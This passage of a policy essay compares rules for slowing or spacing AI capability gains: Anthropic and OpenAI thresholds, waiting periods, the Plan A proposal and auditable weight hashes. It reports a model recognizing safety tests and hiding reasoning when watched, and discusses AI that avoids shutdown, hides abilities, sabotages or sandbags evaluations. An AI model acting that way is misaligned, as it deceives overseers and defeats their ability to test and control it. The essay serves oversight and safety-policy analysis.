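A limit on log-perplexity alone would also miss gains made after pretraining, which probably account for most of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Pachocki and OpenAI would combine the limit with other measures. Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and later methods mostly bring them out. Even if he is right, the model becomes more powerful when those abilities are brought out, so overseers need a rule that covers these later gains.

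OpenAI's idea of a limit relative to people comes closer to what matters for gradual trust, because an AI's chance of defeating its overseers depends on their abilities as well as its own. Better defenses should therefore allow a higher limit. But a single comparison with people would be hard to make, because the same model might be far better than any human at breaking into computers and much worse at winning over the people who guard them.

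In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after staff found that GPT-6 Astra was extremely good at hacking.

The same account shows how weak a requirement for evidence can be. Astra recognized about half of its safety tests as tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. A threshold based on monitoring would help here only if an inconclusive result counted as a failure.

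### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, sets out a plan to control the speed of AI progress worldwide. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes it as a wish list rather than a prediction. The plan describes, year by year until 2040, what might happen if the United States made only good choices and other countries behaved realistically.

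The plan depends on a deal between the United States and China that neither could easily cheat on. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them to data centers that both could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, development of the most advanced AI would pause for a couple of years. Progress would then continue at a moderate pace.

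Going too slowly would have dangers of its own, and Alexander lists three.

- The deal might collapse. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.
- A country could secretly use the missing 1.5% of chips to build a dangerous military AI. The AI Futures Project thinks this would take more than a decade.
- Chips and algorithms will keep improving, so a small laboratory might eventually be able to train a dangerous AI that inspectors would never find.

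The countries should therefore aim to get what they want from the deal within a decade or two. Slower progress makes each step smaller if people keep making decisions as often as before. But the two-year pause could lead to one large step, because the first training run afterward could use all the ideas that accumulated during it. Inspectors would have to limit that run separately.

Semafor compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed, which is a fair criticism of its chances. But the plan also includes a serious answer to cheating, whereas most of the companies' own proposals rely on trust.

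### What each rule limits

| Rule | What it mainly limits | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Growth between tests | 4 times effective compute, with a sixfold buffer |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Evidence about risk | A report every 3 to 6 months |
| Amodei's proposal | Time before a model helps build the next | 60 to 90 days |
| Anthropic's trial | Time before a model helps build the next | 14 days |
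| Anthropic's delayed pretraining | Time before one training run | At least 6 weeks |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Capability, until monitoring improves | Not yet set |
| Plan A | Speed of progress worldwide | A pause of about 2 years, then moderate growth |

Each kind of limit leaves a gap when a company uses it alone. If only size is limited, a company could take ten small steps in a week and study none of them, and if only timing is limited, it could take one enormous step after a long wait. A company that needs only evidence to proceed relies on tests that a capable model may recognize as tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy came closest to covering all three gaps, since it set a multiple and a calendar interval and required a pause if the precautions weren't ready.

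A wait could limit the size of steps as well as their speed if larger steps required longer waits. For example, a company might wait 30 days for each doubling of a model's time horizon since the last model that completed its wait. A doubling would then mean a wait of 30 days, and an eightfold increase would mean 90 days. Companies could still take large steps, but they would have less reason to do so and would have more time to study each one.

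### Checking from outside

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run or will see the run begin. The 14-day rule also exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October filing for its share offering. Tech Trenches takes that filing as a reason to believe the delay is real, because false statements to investors can bring legal trouble.

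Amodei's proposals partly address this criticism. He wants the law to require AI companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. METR's three months of work inside Anthropic suggest that outsiders can learn a lot this way, although its published report was heavily redacted.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes a wait that outsiders could check more easily. The company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. It could use the model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. If the company changed the weights, the fingerprint would no longer match. The auditor would still need to see which models the company was running, since a hash can't reveal secret use of a model that the company never registered.

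The rule would cover any model that is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. If the rule instead compared each model with the one immediately before it, a company could avoid every wait by making many small improvements. annawang also decided against stopping the training of the next model during the wait, because companies might then submit fewer intermediate versions for testing and save up their ideas for a larger jump.

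### Pressure from rivals

Häggström's main objection to Amodei is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait on its own. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its competitors do. Anthropic argues in its 2026 policy that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore promises to delay highly capable models only when it has a clear lead and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or when all its competitors have strong safety measures and it needs to match them. It makes no firm promise to stop in the more likely situation of a close race with at least one careless rival.

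OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions. 80,000 Hours sums this up as a company saying that it might have to cut corners if someone else does, which is harsher than the actual wording.

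A law that applied to every American developer would reduce competitive pressure among them but not from China. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so even a six-week delay is substantial. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If American companies released models six months later, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing or automated research to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

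In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress write that they aren't certain a deliberate slowdown would do more good than harm. They recommend that the government prepare thresholds for automated AI research now. If companies crossed one, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

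### Where the numbers come from

None of these numbers comes from an estimate of when a disloyal AI could successfully defect. Anthropic chose a sixfold buffer that was larger than its fourfold interval, which is a sensible way to avoid missing a threshold, but most of its thresholds concerned things like help with weapons. Amodei doesn't relate his proposed wait of 60 to 90 days to how quickly an AI's chance of a successful defection might rise, and OpenAI doesn't relate its thresholds to that chance.

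Some of the companies' descriptions fit an AI in the survivable range much better than their numbers do. In 2023 Anthropic guessed that a model at its fourth safety level might be able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it, which fits such an AI fairly well. Anthropic also warned that a model at this level might hide its abilities during tests, and that it might be hard to predict what many models could do together.

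The 2026 policy has a threshold for AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets, have a moderate ability to act independently and deceive, and could plausibly commit sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The threshold therefore concerns power, which includes access as well as capability. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't carry out such sabotage, but it sets no maximum for the probability that sabotage succeeds and no limit on how much that probability may rise in one step.

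A rule could set such a limit directly. In the earlier example, the survivable range ran from a 20% chance of success to 50%, or from odds of 1:4 to 1:1. If no step could more than double the odds, at least two steps would end inside that range, however steeply the AI's chance of success rose with capability. Developers would need to estimate the odds before each step, perhaps by having people and AI models attempt sabotage in a realistic copy of the company's systems. A disloyal model could do badly on purpose in these tests, so developers would need a way to measure its abilities that doesn't depend on its cooperation.
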